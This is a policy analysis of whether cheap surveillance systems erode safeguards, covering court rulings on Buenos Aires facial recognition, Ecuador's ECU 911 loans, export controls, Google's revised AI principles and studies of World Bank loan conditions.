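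City Law 5688 permitted searches only for people on the CONARC list or named in a court order, so the queries about other people were a clear breach that the court could rule on. The city had added facial recognition to that law through an amendment, which ODIA was also challenging, and had thereby made its promise to search only for fugitives legally binding.

The raid mattered because Gallardo sent people to fetch the records, whereas a regulator or judge usually has to ask the police for evidence. When the auditors in Mauritius asked for the leases, they received only extracts.

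The city got the Superior Court to remove the first judge from the case in July 2022, after the expert report was finished, and Judge Elena Liberatori took over. In September she ruled that the city had introduced the system unconstitutionally, and the appeal court upheld her ruling in April 2023. Her judgment, *O.D.I.A. y otros contra GCBA sobre amparo* (2022), records the argument that other places had held wide public debates before using such systems.

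Judge Liberatori allowed the city to use facial recognition only if it set up the control bodies the law required and those bodies worked properly, according to the law firm Marval's *Buenos Aires Face Recognition System Declared Unconstitutional* (2022). Future of Privacy Forum's *Judge declares Buenos Aires' Fugitive Facial Recognition System Unconstitutional* notes that she treated privacy as a right with collective relevance, which very few courts have done. This approach suits surveillance cases because most of the 7.5 million people the police looked up never learned of it and could not have sued for themselves.

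### How the system came back

Even after the ruling, the city legislature has not set up its oversight commission, and the ombudsman's office never filed the reports it owed, according to JURIST's *Amnesty International decries Argentina's expanding AI surveillance as tool of social control*. The form of the audit was also still undecided in October 2026. In the simplest kind, an auditor compares the system's inputs with its outputs. A deeper audit examines the data and its effect on privacy, and the most thorough takes the software apart and tests each module. A licence holder like Danaide could at most have offered the simplest kind.

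Abel reports that by October 2026 the court had lifted the suspension on condition that the system can be audited. The supplier may not use the city's camera footage to train its own AI, which is close to what Zimbabwe reportedly allowed CloudWalk to do. The city also plans to load each profile at a judge's request, so that the software no longer copies the whole list. The litigation produced all of these substantial gains after the purchase.

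But the city also turned to a new supplier, reportedly Clearview AI, an American company whose database holds more than 70 billion face images gathered from the internet. Amnesty International's *Estado de vigilancia* (2026) dates the city's Clearview contract to November 2025, while the old system was still suspended. France had fined the company €20 million for processing biometric data unlawfully, and the Netherlands €30.5 million. Clearview's system searches its database for a face from a photograph the police already have, so a ruling about live cameras did not obviously cover it.

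Clearview is also very cheap. Argentina's national security ministry paid $33,500 for its licence in October 2025, roughly the value of four of the cameras that Huawei gave Valenciennes. The ministry bought the licence by direct award, and Buenos Aires city prosecutors renewed theirs the same way in 2026, on the grounds that only one company could supply it (Ministerio Público Fiscal de la CABA, 2026). Such a small purchase attracts little attention, and the ministry could make it without a loan or a debate. Amnesty has no evidence of how the national agencies use their licences. The ministry says that police use facial recognition only after the event, in investigations authorised by a judge.

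The ruling also applied only to the capital. *Reconocimiento facial* (Brodersen, 2025) reports that similar systems have been spreading in several Argentine provinces.

### Ecuador: expensive credit and little review

Ecuador's ECU 911 combines emergency calls and street cameras in a national system. The China Development Bank lent $240 million for it, the state-owned company CEIEC and Huawei built it, and the national oil company Petroecuador provided the collateral, according to AidData.

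The main loan to Ecuador carried a fixed interest rate of 7.159% for eight years, with two years' grace, while Mauritius and Mongolia paid 2% over twenty years. With yearly payments, Ecuador would pay about $94 million in interest. By the method used for the other loans, the grant element is about 11% at a discount rate of 10%, and AidData puts it at just under 10%. At a discount rate of 5%, it is minus 10%, meaning that the repayments were worth more than the loan. Ecuador had defaulted on its bonds in 2008 and could hardly have borrowed at 5%, so the loan may still have been its best offer. The loan's terms do not fit the description in *Hecho en China y exportado a Ecuador*, from the Mexican university UNAM, of Beijing helping poor countries to get surveillance technology at very low prices.

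The terms tied Ecuador to its suppliers and left little room for independent audits, according to Autonomía Digital's *The Impact of China's Digital Security Model in Ecuador* (2026). The protocols were closed, and the system could barely run without the foreign companies. TechNode's *China faces criticism for surveillance systems sold to Ecuador* (2019), citing a New York Times investigation, reports that intelligence agencies that had pursued the previous president's opponents had access to the footage. The investigation did not stop the network. AidData counted about 4,300 cameras, and by 2021 there were more than 6,600.

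Ecuador had no general data-protection act until 2021. By then, ECU 911 had been buying Huawei equipment for at least seven years. Before the act, campaigners had no impact assessment to challenge and no data-protection commissioner to complain to.

The lender was not responsible for all of this. *Cooperation Between Ecuador and China in Security Technologies*, based on interviews with people involved, argues that the foreign policy of successive Ecuadorean governments shaped the system's design, construction and later decay. Those governments could have appointed an auditor for the parts they controlled. Official figures also suggest the system had some success, since recorded crime fell by 11.8% between its launch and January 2018, but that figure does not isolate the effect of the cameras.

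### Why the safeguards held

| Place | Rule | Who raised the objection | Decision | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | Assess high-risk processing before it starts | Campaigners and the commissioner | Both assessments rejected | Cameras, and fines based on footage |
| Como | A national law must authorise facial recognition | The data protection authority | Facial recognition barred | Cameras with the function switched off |
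| Buenos Aires | Search only for listed fugitives or by court order | A digital-rights group, in court | Suspended, then ruled unconstitutional | Cameras, and facial recognition allowed again if audited |
| Ecuador | No general data-protection act before 2021 | Journalists and campaigners | None | A network that kept growing |

A law that predates the contract helps but isn't essential. Serbia's ministry signed with Huawei before the new data-protection law existed, and Buenos Aires wrote its limits on facial recognition into law after the system had started. Both rules governed use, so they applied to systems the government had already bought, but an access log or a tamper-proof record has to be built by an engineer. An audit can also take longer than a ruling. In Buenos Aires, Judge Liberatori ruled within months of taking over the case, but four years later the audit was still being planned.

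The law also has to cover the police, and governments can avoid the data protection acts in Mauritius, Kenya and Nigeria by invoking national security. Como could not do this because the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, based its decision on a directive written for police forces.

The three bodies had different powers. The Garante can open a case based on a newspaper report, and an Argentine judge can search a ministry, but only after somebody sues. Marinović's main powers were to inspect and to publish an opinion, and he relied on the ministry to comply. This was the most fragile of the three safeguards, but it survived two attempts to change the law.

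Campaigners supplied much of the expertise. SHARE and its partners had already criticized the ministry's assessment in detail by the time the commissioner published his opinion, and ODIA pursued its case through a refusal, an appeal and a change of judge. This fits Carter and Carter's tentative finding that civil society, courts and the media protect people best. Ecuador also had campaigners and an international newspaper investigation, but no body there was obliged to respond to them.

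The price of the cameras played no visible part in any of these decisions. In the example of the two offers, the minister may give up safeguards in exchange for a discount. Marinović, the Garante and Liberatori had no discount to gain, so a low price gave them no reason to consent. The erosion argument is therefore stronger for safeguards that the buyer chooses than for those that somebody else controls.

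Low prices could still overwhelm an independent regulator with work. Suppose an authority can examine ten systems a year and cities install ten. If a price cut doubles installations, half go unexamined, although no law has changed and no city has lowered its standards. Argentina's provinces and licences costing $33,500 suggest that this is a real danger.

### Whether these countries are a fair comparison

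Italy, Serbia and Argentina have richer governments and stronger institutions than most buyers of Chinese systems, so their experience may have little bearing on Uganda or Guinea. This is largely true of Italy, because its authority enforces European Union law, which no African buyer has behind it. Even Serbia, as a candidate for EU membership, had a reason to copy European data protection rules.

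Wealth is a weaker explanation for the other cases. Serbia, Argentina and Ecuador are all upper-middle-income countries, and Freedom House rated both Serbia and Ecuador partly free in 2019, but Belgrade's police had to answer a commissioner, unlike Quito's. Income doesn't explain the difference within Argentina either. A lawsuit stopped the system in one of the country's richest places, while provinces under the same national constitution went ahead.

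The institutional half of the objection is harder to answer because these cases were chosen for having a safeguard that worked. Nobody has counted the cities where a similar complaint failed or was never made. The cameras' prices in Belgrade, Como and Buenos Aires are also unknown, so the cases cannot show that the safeguards withstood a large discount. They do show that a government can buy a foreign system secretly or in a hurry and still lose the use of its most intrusive function.

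A poorer country with a regulator would be a fairer test, and Kenya now comes closest. It has a data-protection commissioner, experienced campaigners and a Huawei network that started without an assessment. The 2014 contract would not by itself stop the commissioner from demanding an assessment today, just as Serbia's contract did not, but the national-security exception might.

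## How other sellers and lenders respond

A regulator in Belgrade or Como could limit a system regardless of who sold it. Most buyers have no regulator that strong, so their citizens depend more on the conditions that companies and banks set before they sell or lend. In a general race to the bottom, cheap offers would push those companies and banks to drop their conditions.

### Companies that refused customers

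Beraja and colleagues found that only three of the 23 American companies in the deal data had published a ban on some sales of surveillance AI. IBM's ban depended on the type of regime, Microsoft's covered police departments, and Google's covered all governments.

The timing doesn't fit well with the idea of a race to weaken safeguards. Microsoft's ban came first, in 2018, four years after Huawei's cameras were installed in Nairobi. If pressure from cheaper competitors had been eroding safeguards, these companies should have been relaxing their terms by then. Instead, they tightened them as the issue was becoming politically sensitive.

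American companies may have lost few sales to the bans. They averaged 0.8 deals with each autocracy or weak democracy, compared with 2.4 with each mature democracy. Both this pattern and the Chinese tilt towards less democratic countries predate the bans, so Beraja and colleagues conclude that American restrictions do not explain the tilt. American companies may not disclose embarrassing sales, but one announced a deal with Kuwait in a press release, and the results hardly change when the United States is excluded from the comparison.

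Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in 2019 that the company had declined to put facial recognition on cameras across the capital of a country that Freedom House rated "not free", a project similar to a Safe City contract. IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition in 2020, but in 2023 it took a British government contract for a biometrics platform that includes face matching. A ban based on regime type would allow that sale, so the contract is not evidence that IBM relaxed its limits because of Chinese prices.

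A government that Microsoft turns away gets no access logs or accuracy tests from the company and can look for another supplier, so the refusal does not protect the people who live under that government. Chinese companies also compete with sellers from outside the United States. In smart-city systems, they had 158 deals, and German companies came second with 124.

### Google's change of principles

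Google has made the clearest reversal. In 2018 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company would not design or deploy AI for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", according to Fortune (2025). On 4 February 2025 Google removed that promise and a similar one about weapons.

Google's new AI principles promise "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, as quoted in The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2025). US Senator Ed Markey objected. His office's *Letter to Google on AI Principles Revisions* calls the company's announcement vague and complains that the closest it came to mentioning the deletions was a commitment to pursue AI responsibly.

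Google's old promise ruled out surveillance that violated international norms. It was weaker than it sounded, because Google itself decided which surveillance violated them. Outsiders could still point to a sale and argue that it broke the promise. That is much harder now that the company promises only "appropriate" oversight.

Google gave its reasons in a blog post by James Manyika, a senior vice-president, and Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory. According to Fortune's *Google's AI views evolve in an increasingly complex geopolitical landscape* (2025), they described a global competition for AI leadership amid complicated geopolitics and wrote that democracies should lead. SiliconANGLE (2025) quotes their other reason, that AI had become "a general-purpose technology" used by billions of people.

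Neither reason involves a customer leaving for a cheaper supplier. The company did loosen its terms, and competition with other countries was part of the explanation, but that competition was for leadership, not camera contracts.

### What export controls cover

Governments can set conditions that bind all their exporters, so that no company loses business to a less careful one at home. The European Union's 2021 regulation on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, does this for "cyber-surveillance items". These are products specially designed to monitor people covertly through data from information and telecommunication systems. If a national authority warns an exporter that the buyer may use such an item for internal repression or serious human-rights violations, the exporter needs a licence, even if the item is not on the EU's control list.

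Street cameras mostly fall outside this definition, because they film a street rather than tap a network. The European Commission took that view in its 2024 guidance. It said the definition could cover facial recognition software that analyses stored video, but only if specially designed for covert surveillance. A German company could therefore probably sell most of a Safe City package without a licence of this kind.

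The European Commission had proposed wider export controls in 2016. Technology companies argued that rules binding only Europeans would send customers to suppliers elsewhere, and the final text is narrower than the proposal. This is close to how a race to the bottom would work, although the companies were warning about sales they might lose and had an obvious interest in lighter rules. The EU still has more human-rights control over surveillance exports than it had before.

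American restrictions mainly target Chinese companies. In 2019 the Commerce Department put Hikvision, Dahua and SenseTime on its Entity List over the surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, so American suppliers needed a licence to sell to them. Another law bars federal agencies from buying equipment from Huawei, ZTE, Hikvision or Dahua. These measures can make Chinese cameras harder to build or keep them out of federal buildings, but they don't restrict how foreign buyers such as the Kenyan police use them.

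Since 2020 American officials have been able to weigh human rights in most export licence decisions, but ordinary cameras rarely need a licence. In July 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring a licence for facial recognition systems designed for mass surveillance.

China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, requires officials to consider factors such as national security, international obligations and the end user, but not human rights in the buying country. A Chinese seller of face-search software therefore has one fewer export check to pass than a European seller. The difference is small for the cameras themselves, because European export controls barely cover them.

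### An American package

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to promote exports of the "American AI technology stack", and the Commerce Department launched the American AI Exports Program that October, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*. The department's export promotion agency, the International Trade Administration (2025), asked the public how it should invite proposals. Its *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) ran from April to June 2026.

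The programme looks much like the Chinese way of selling. A group of companies must offer a full package, from chips, data systems and AI models to cybersecurity and finished applications. The examples of applications include defence and government administration but not policing, though the list is not exhaustive. If the department approves a package, American officials promote it abroad, and the companies may get faster export licensing and referrals for government finance. They can ask for loans, credit guarantees, political risk insurance or equity investment, but the government promises none of these.

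The agency lists four things that officials will consider:

1. whether the proposal meets the programme's requirements;
2. whether it advances the aims of the executive order;
3. its national security posture, including end uses and end users;
4. its cybersecurity.

The list does not include human rights. Applicants must describe their privacy and security measures, but the stated purpose of those measures is "to secure the provided software and AI systems". Such measures protect a police database from intruders, but they do not limit how the police use the data on the people in it.

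Officials could use the criterion on end uses and end users to refuse a package meant for a repressive police force. They will often be unable to do so at this stage, because companies are allowed to apply without naming a buyer or knowing who the end users will be. The check would have to come later, during export licensing, if the particular sale needs a licence.

William Kimmitt, the under secretary in charge, said the programme would help to ensure that AI infrastructure is built on "American technology, standards, and values", according to the International Trade Administration. The standards in the programme's criteria are for cybersecurity, and the criteria do not spell out the values. Because the programme is new, leaving the values undefined did not remove a condition that American exporters used to face. When the agency published its *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion,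 Next Steps* in July 2026, companies had submitted 78 applications and the Secretary of Commerce had not yet decided on them.

American finance could lead to more safeguards or fewer. In the example of the two offers, company A charges 108 with safeguards and 100 without, and company B charges 80 without. If A's government covers 25 of its price, A's system with safeguards costs the buyer 83, and a lukewarm government that values safeguards at 10 buys it instead of B's. But A can now also win governments that put no value on safeguards, by leaving them out and charging 75. Without the finance, leaving them out won A no business, because its system still cost 100 against B's 80.

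If A got the 25 in finance only for systems with safeguards, every buyer who valued safeguards at more than 3 would choose A, including many that would never have paid the full 8 for them. Raising the finance to 28 would bring in every buyer who valued safeguards at all. Governments that dislike oversight would still buy from B.

### Fewer conditions on World Bank loans

The best evidence of a race comes from lending. The World Bank attaches conditions to some of its loans, such as cutting a deficit or selling a state company. Hernandez asked whether African governments got easier terms from the Bank once China also offered them money (*Are “New” Donors Challenging World Bank Conditionality?*, 2015).

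Lenders may ask for fewer reforms after seeing a borrower choose a rival's offer. After Angola's civil war ended in 2002, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) offered to help pay for reconstruction if the government opened its markets and became more transparent. Angola instead accepted China's offer of $2 billion in loans backed by oil.

Hernandez used data on 54 African countries from 1980 to 2013, although his figures for Chinese aid begin in 2000. He counted the average number of conditions per World Bank project in each country and year. In simplified form, the model is

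log(N) = β₀ + β₁F + β₂W + β₃C + controls + country effect + year effect

N is the expected number of conditions, F the number of policy fields they cover, W the size of the Bank's loans, and C the logarithm of Chinese aid in the previous year. The country effect controls for a country's permanent characteristics, and the year effect controls for changes that affect all borrowers at once. The year effect is needed because the average number of conditions rose from 6.5 in 1980 to 36.5 in 1988 and fell to 7.6 by 2013, regardless of Chinese aid.

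The estimate for C associates a one-log-point rise in Chinese aid (multiplying it by about 2.7) with 16% fewer conditions the following year. Doubling the aid would then remove about 11%, or roughly two conditions out of 20. The abstract of the published version (Hernandez 2017) instead gives 15% fewer conditions for every percentage-point increase in Chinese aid. That is hard to believe, because a 10% rise in aid would then remove four-fifths of the conditions, so the log-point version is the sensible one.

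The result loses statistical significance in one version of the model that keeps only the controls that matter. It also disappears in countries that get typical amounts of aid from both Kuwait and China, since Kuwaiti aid is associated with more conditions. Hernandez expected middle-income countries to benefit most from Chinese competition because they have more bargaining power, but he found the effect only in low-income ones. He could only count conditions, so a demand to publish a report gets the same weight as a demand to privatise the railways.

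*Pleasing the Principal* (Clark and Dolan, 2020) covers about 600 World Bank loans worldwide from 2005 to 2018 and counts only binding conditions, which a government must meet before it gets the money. One standard deviation more Chinese aid went with about 2% fewer conditions, with a margin of error from 5% fewer to 1% more. Hernandez uses different units, but an effect of the size he reports should have been easier to detect.

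A borrower's closeness to Washington mattered more. Countries that voted least like the United States at the United Nations got about 30% more conditions on their World Bank loans than those that voted most like it. Clark and Dolan interviewed Bank officials and concluded that staff design programmes to suit American preferences without being asked. In 2012 the Bank decided that its loans had too many conditions, and the usual number fell from 10 or 11 to 7 or 8. Competition may have contributed to that decision, but the officials described it as a judgement about how many conditions a loan should have.

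The two studies may both be right. *Assessing the Impact of China's Aid on the World Bank Conditionality* (Maroof, 2020) extended Hernandez's question to 132 countries and found that Chinese aid was associated with fewer binding World Bank conditions in Africa but not elsewhere. If lenders do loosen their conditions to compete with China, they seem to do so in Africa, which receives more Chinese aid than any other region.

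A lender that offers something valuable can maintain its conditions even when a competitor offers a loan. In 2008 the Democratic Republic of the Congo was considering a $9.2 billion Chinese deal secured by mines. Signing it would have disqualified the country from large-scale debt relief, so the government cut the loan to $3 billion and removed the mines as security.

### Chinese lenders and borrowed rules

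For most of two decades, Chinese state lenders competed partly by offering quick approval, contracts without competitive bidding, and lighter environmental, social and governance rules, according to AidData's *Belt and Road Reboot* (2023). They have since changed this approach, which suggests that competition does not always push standards down.

Chinese lenders strengthened their safeguards for a while. In *How Beijing is adapting the Belt and Road Initiative*, AidData researchers Escobar and Thome (2025) graded the written safeguards on Chinese infrastructure finance by whether they set rules, monitored compliance and penalised breaches. In 2021, 57% of new commitments had strong safeguards. The motive was practical, as more than half of the projects financed between 2000 and 2017 had run into serious environmental, social or governance problems.

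The lenders joined Western commercial banks and international institutions in syndicated loans, in which several lenders share one loan. They relied on these partners' stricter rules and did little to reform their own procedures. This resembles the California effect, in which a stricter institution's standards spread to others because adopting them is convenient.

Strong safeguards then became less common, and by 2022 only 21% of new commitments had them, according to preliminary figures. The syndicated share of Chinese infrastructure finance also fell, from 40.5% to 20%. Syndicated loans usually carry floating interest rates, and the US Federal Reserve raised its rates seven times in 2022.

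The share of loans with strong safeguards fell after those loans became expensive, but the published shares don't show how much of the fall came from borrowers switching to laxer lenders and how much from projects that nobody financed. Total lending also fell sharply. Suppose there were 100 equal loans in 2021, 57 of them with strong safeguards. If 46 of those 57 disappeared and the other 43 loans stayed, the strong share would drop to 11 in 54, or about 20%, even if no borrower switched.

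Written safeguards can also fail in practice. A coal power project in Pakistan had the required environmental and social impact assessment, but nobody consulted the people who lived nearby, and they received little compensation for their land.

### Why loan rules are a poor guide to cameras

World Bank conditions are mostly about budgets, markets and public administration. One could in principle require a data-protection law, since the Bank's database has categories for law and justice and for communications. But Hernandez, Clark and Dolan, and Maroof studied the number of conditions, and a country could lose three conditions on customs reform while keeping the one that protected its citizens' data. The Bank also did not compete in the Safe City purchases described earlier, so it had no camera loan whose terms it could relax.

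The Chinese rules address harms different from those of surveillance, such as the flooding of villages by a dam. Angry villagers can delay a dam until the loan goes bad, so the lender has a financial reason to insist on an assessment. A camera network takes up very little land, the people it harms may never find out, and a government that uses it against its opponents can still repay the loan on time. An ordinary environmental and social assessment would be unlikely to cover who may search the footage.

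The lenders also differ. Escobar and Thome found the weakest safeguards in loans made directly by China Eximbank and China Development Bank, which provided most of the Safe City loans whose terms are public. Strong safeguards in a syndicated loan for a power station don't apply to a police contract in Lusaka.

Open competitive bidding is the exception. Strong safeguards typically call for it, and it would have mattered a great deal in Mauritius. Eximbank could require it for surveillance loans even if only Chinese companies were allowed to bid.

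### Price or rivalry

Price competition and rivalry between states are easily confused because Chinese companies are involved in both. In price competition, a seller loses a customer because its system costs more, whereas a government in a geopolitical rivalry wants foreign buyers to use its own country's technology even when the price is the same, and may be reluctant to attach any condition that could put them off.

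| Decision | What happened to conditions | Reason on record |
|---|---|---|
| OECD agreement on export credit, 1978 | Governments limited subsidised credit | To stop competition on the cost of credit |
| World Bank, 2012 | Staff cut the usual number per loan | Loans had too many |
| EU dual-use regulation, 2021 | Some surveillance exports need a licence | Repression and human-rights violations |
| Google's principles, 2025 | Google dropped a promise to refuse some surveillance work | Global competition for AI leadership |
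| American AI Exports Program, 2026 | Criteria do not include human rights | American leadership, less reliance on adversaries' technology |

The documents about technology cite international rivalry. In its call for proposals, the US Commerce Department favours markets where buyers are choosing between American technology and that of a "country of concern", the legal term for certain rival states. Applicants must identify their foreign competitors but do not have to compare prices.

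Price does appear in the documents about credit. According to AidData's *Chasing China*, the wealthy countries of the OECD agreed in 1978 to limit subsidised export credit because otherwise each would have had to match the others' cheap loans. China never joined the agreement. China Eximbank combined a $2 billion loan at commercial rates with a $1.6 billion loan at 2% for a railway in Kenya. The US Export-Import Bank complained to Congress in 2017 that such mixtures brought "near-prohibitive competitive advantages".

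*Chasing China* (Parks, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) finds that the G7 countries are competing with China "via mimicry rather than differentiation". They are cutting aid budgets, lending more on ordinary commercial terms and relaxing their own limits on whom they may finance. This is the closest the evidence comes to showing a race to loosen rules, but the rules being relaxed govern who gets money and why. Nobody has shown that a Western lender dropped a human-rights term from a surveillance loan.

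Cheap credit may also matter less in this competition than it once did. The grant element of Chinese lending overall fell from 7.4% in 2000 to 1.4% in 2023. But most of that lending now goes to richer countries, so a poor country buying cameras may still be offered a loan at 2% interest.

Companies and governments do not always state their real reasons. A company that gave up a principle because it was losing contracts would be unlikely to admit it, and a government that offers loan guarantees to beat a Chinese bid is competing on price even if it describes the policy differently. The American programme may provide some evidence, because the Commerce Department intends to make its menu of approved packages public. If any package includes police software, readers will be able to check whether the description mentions an access log.
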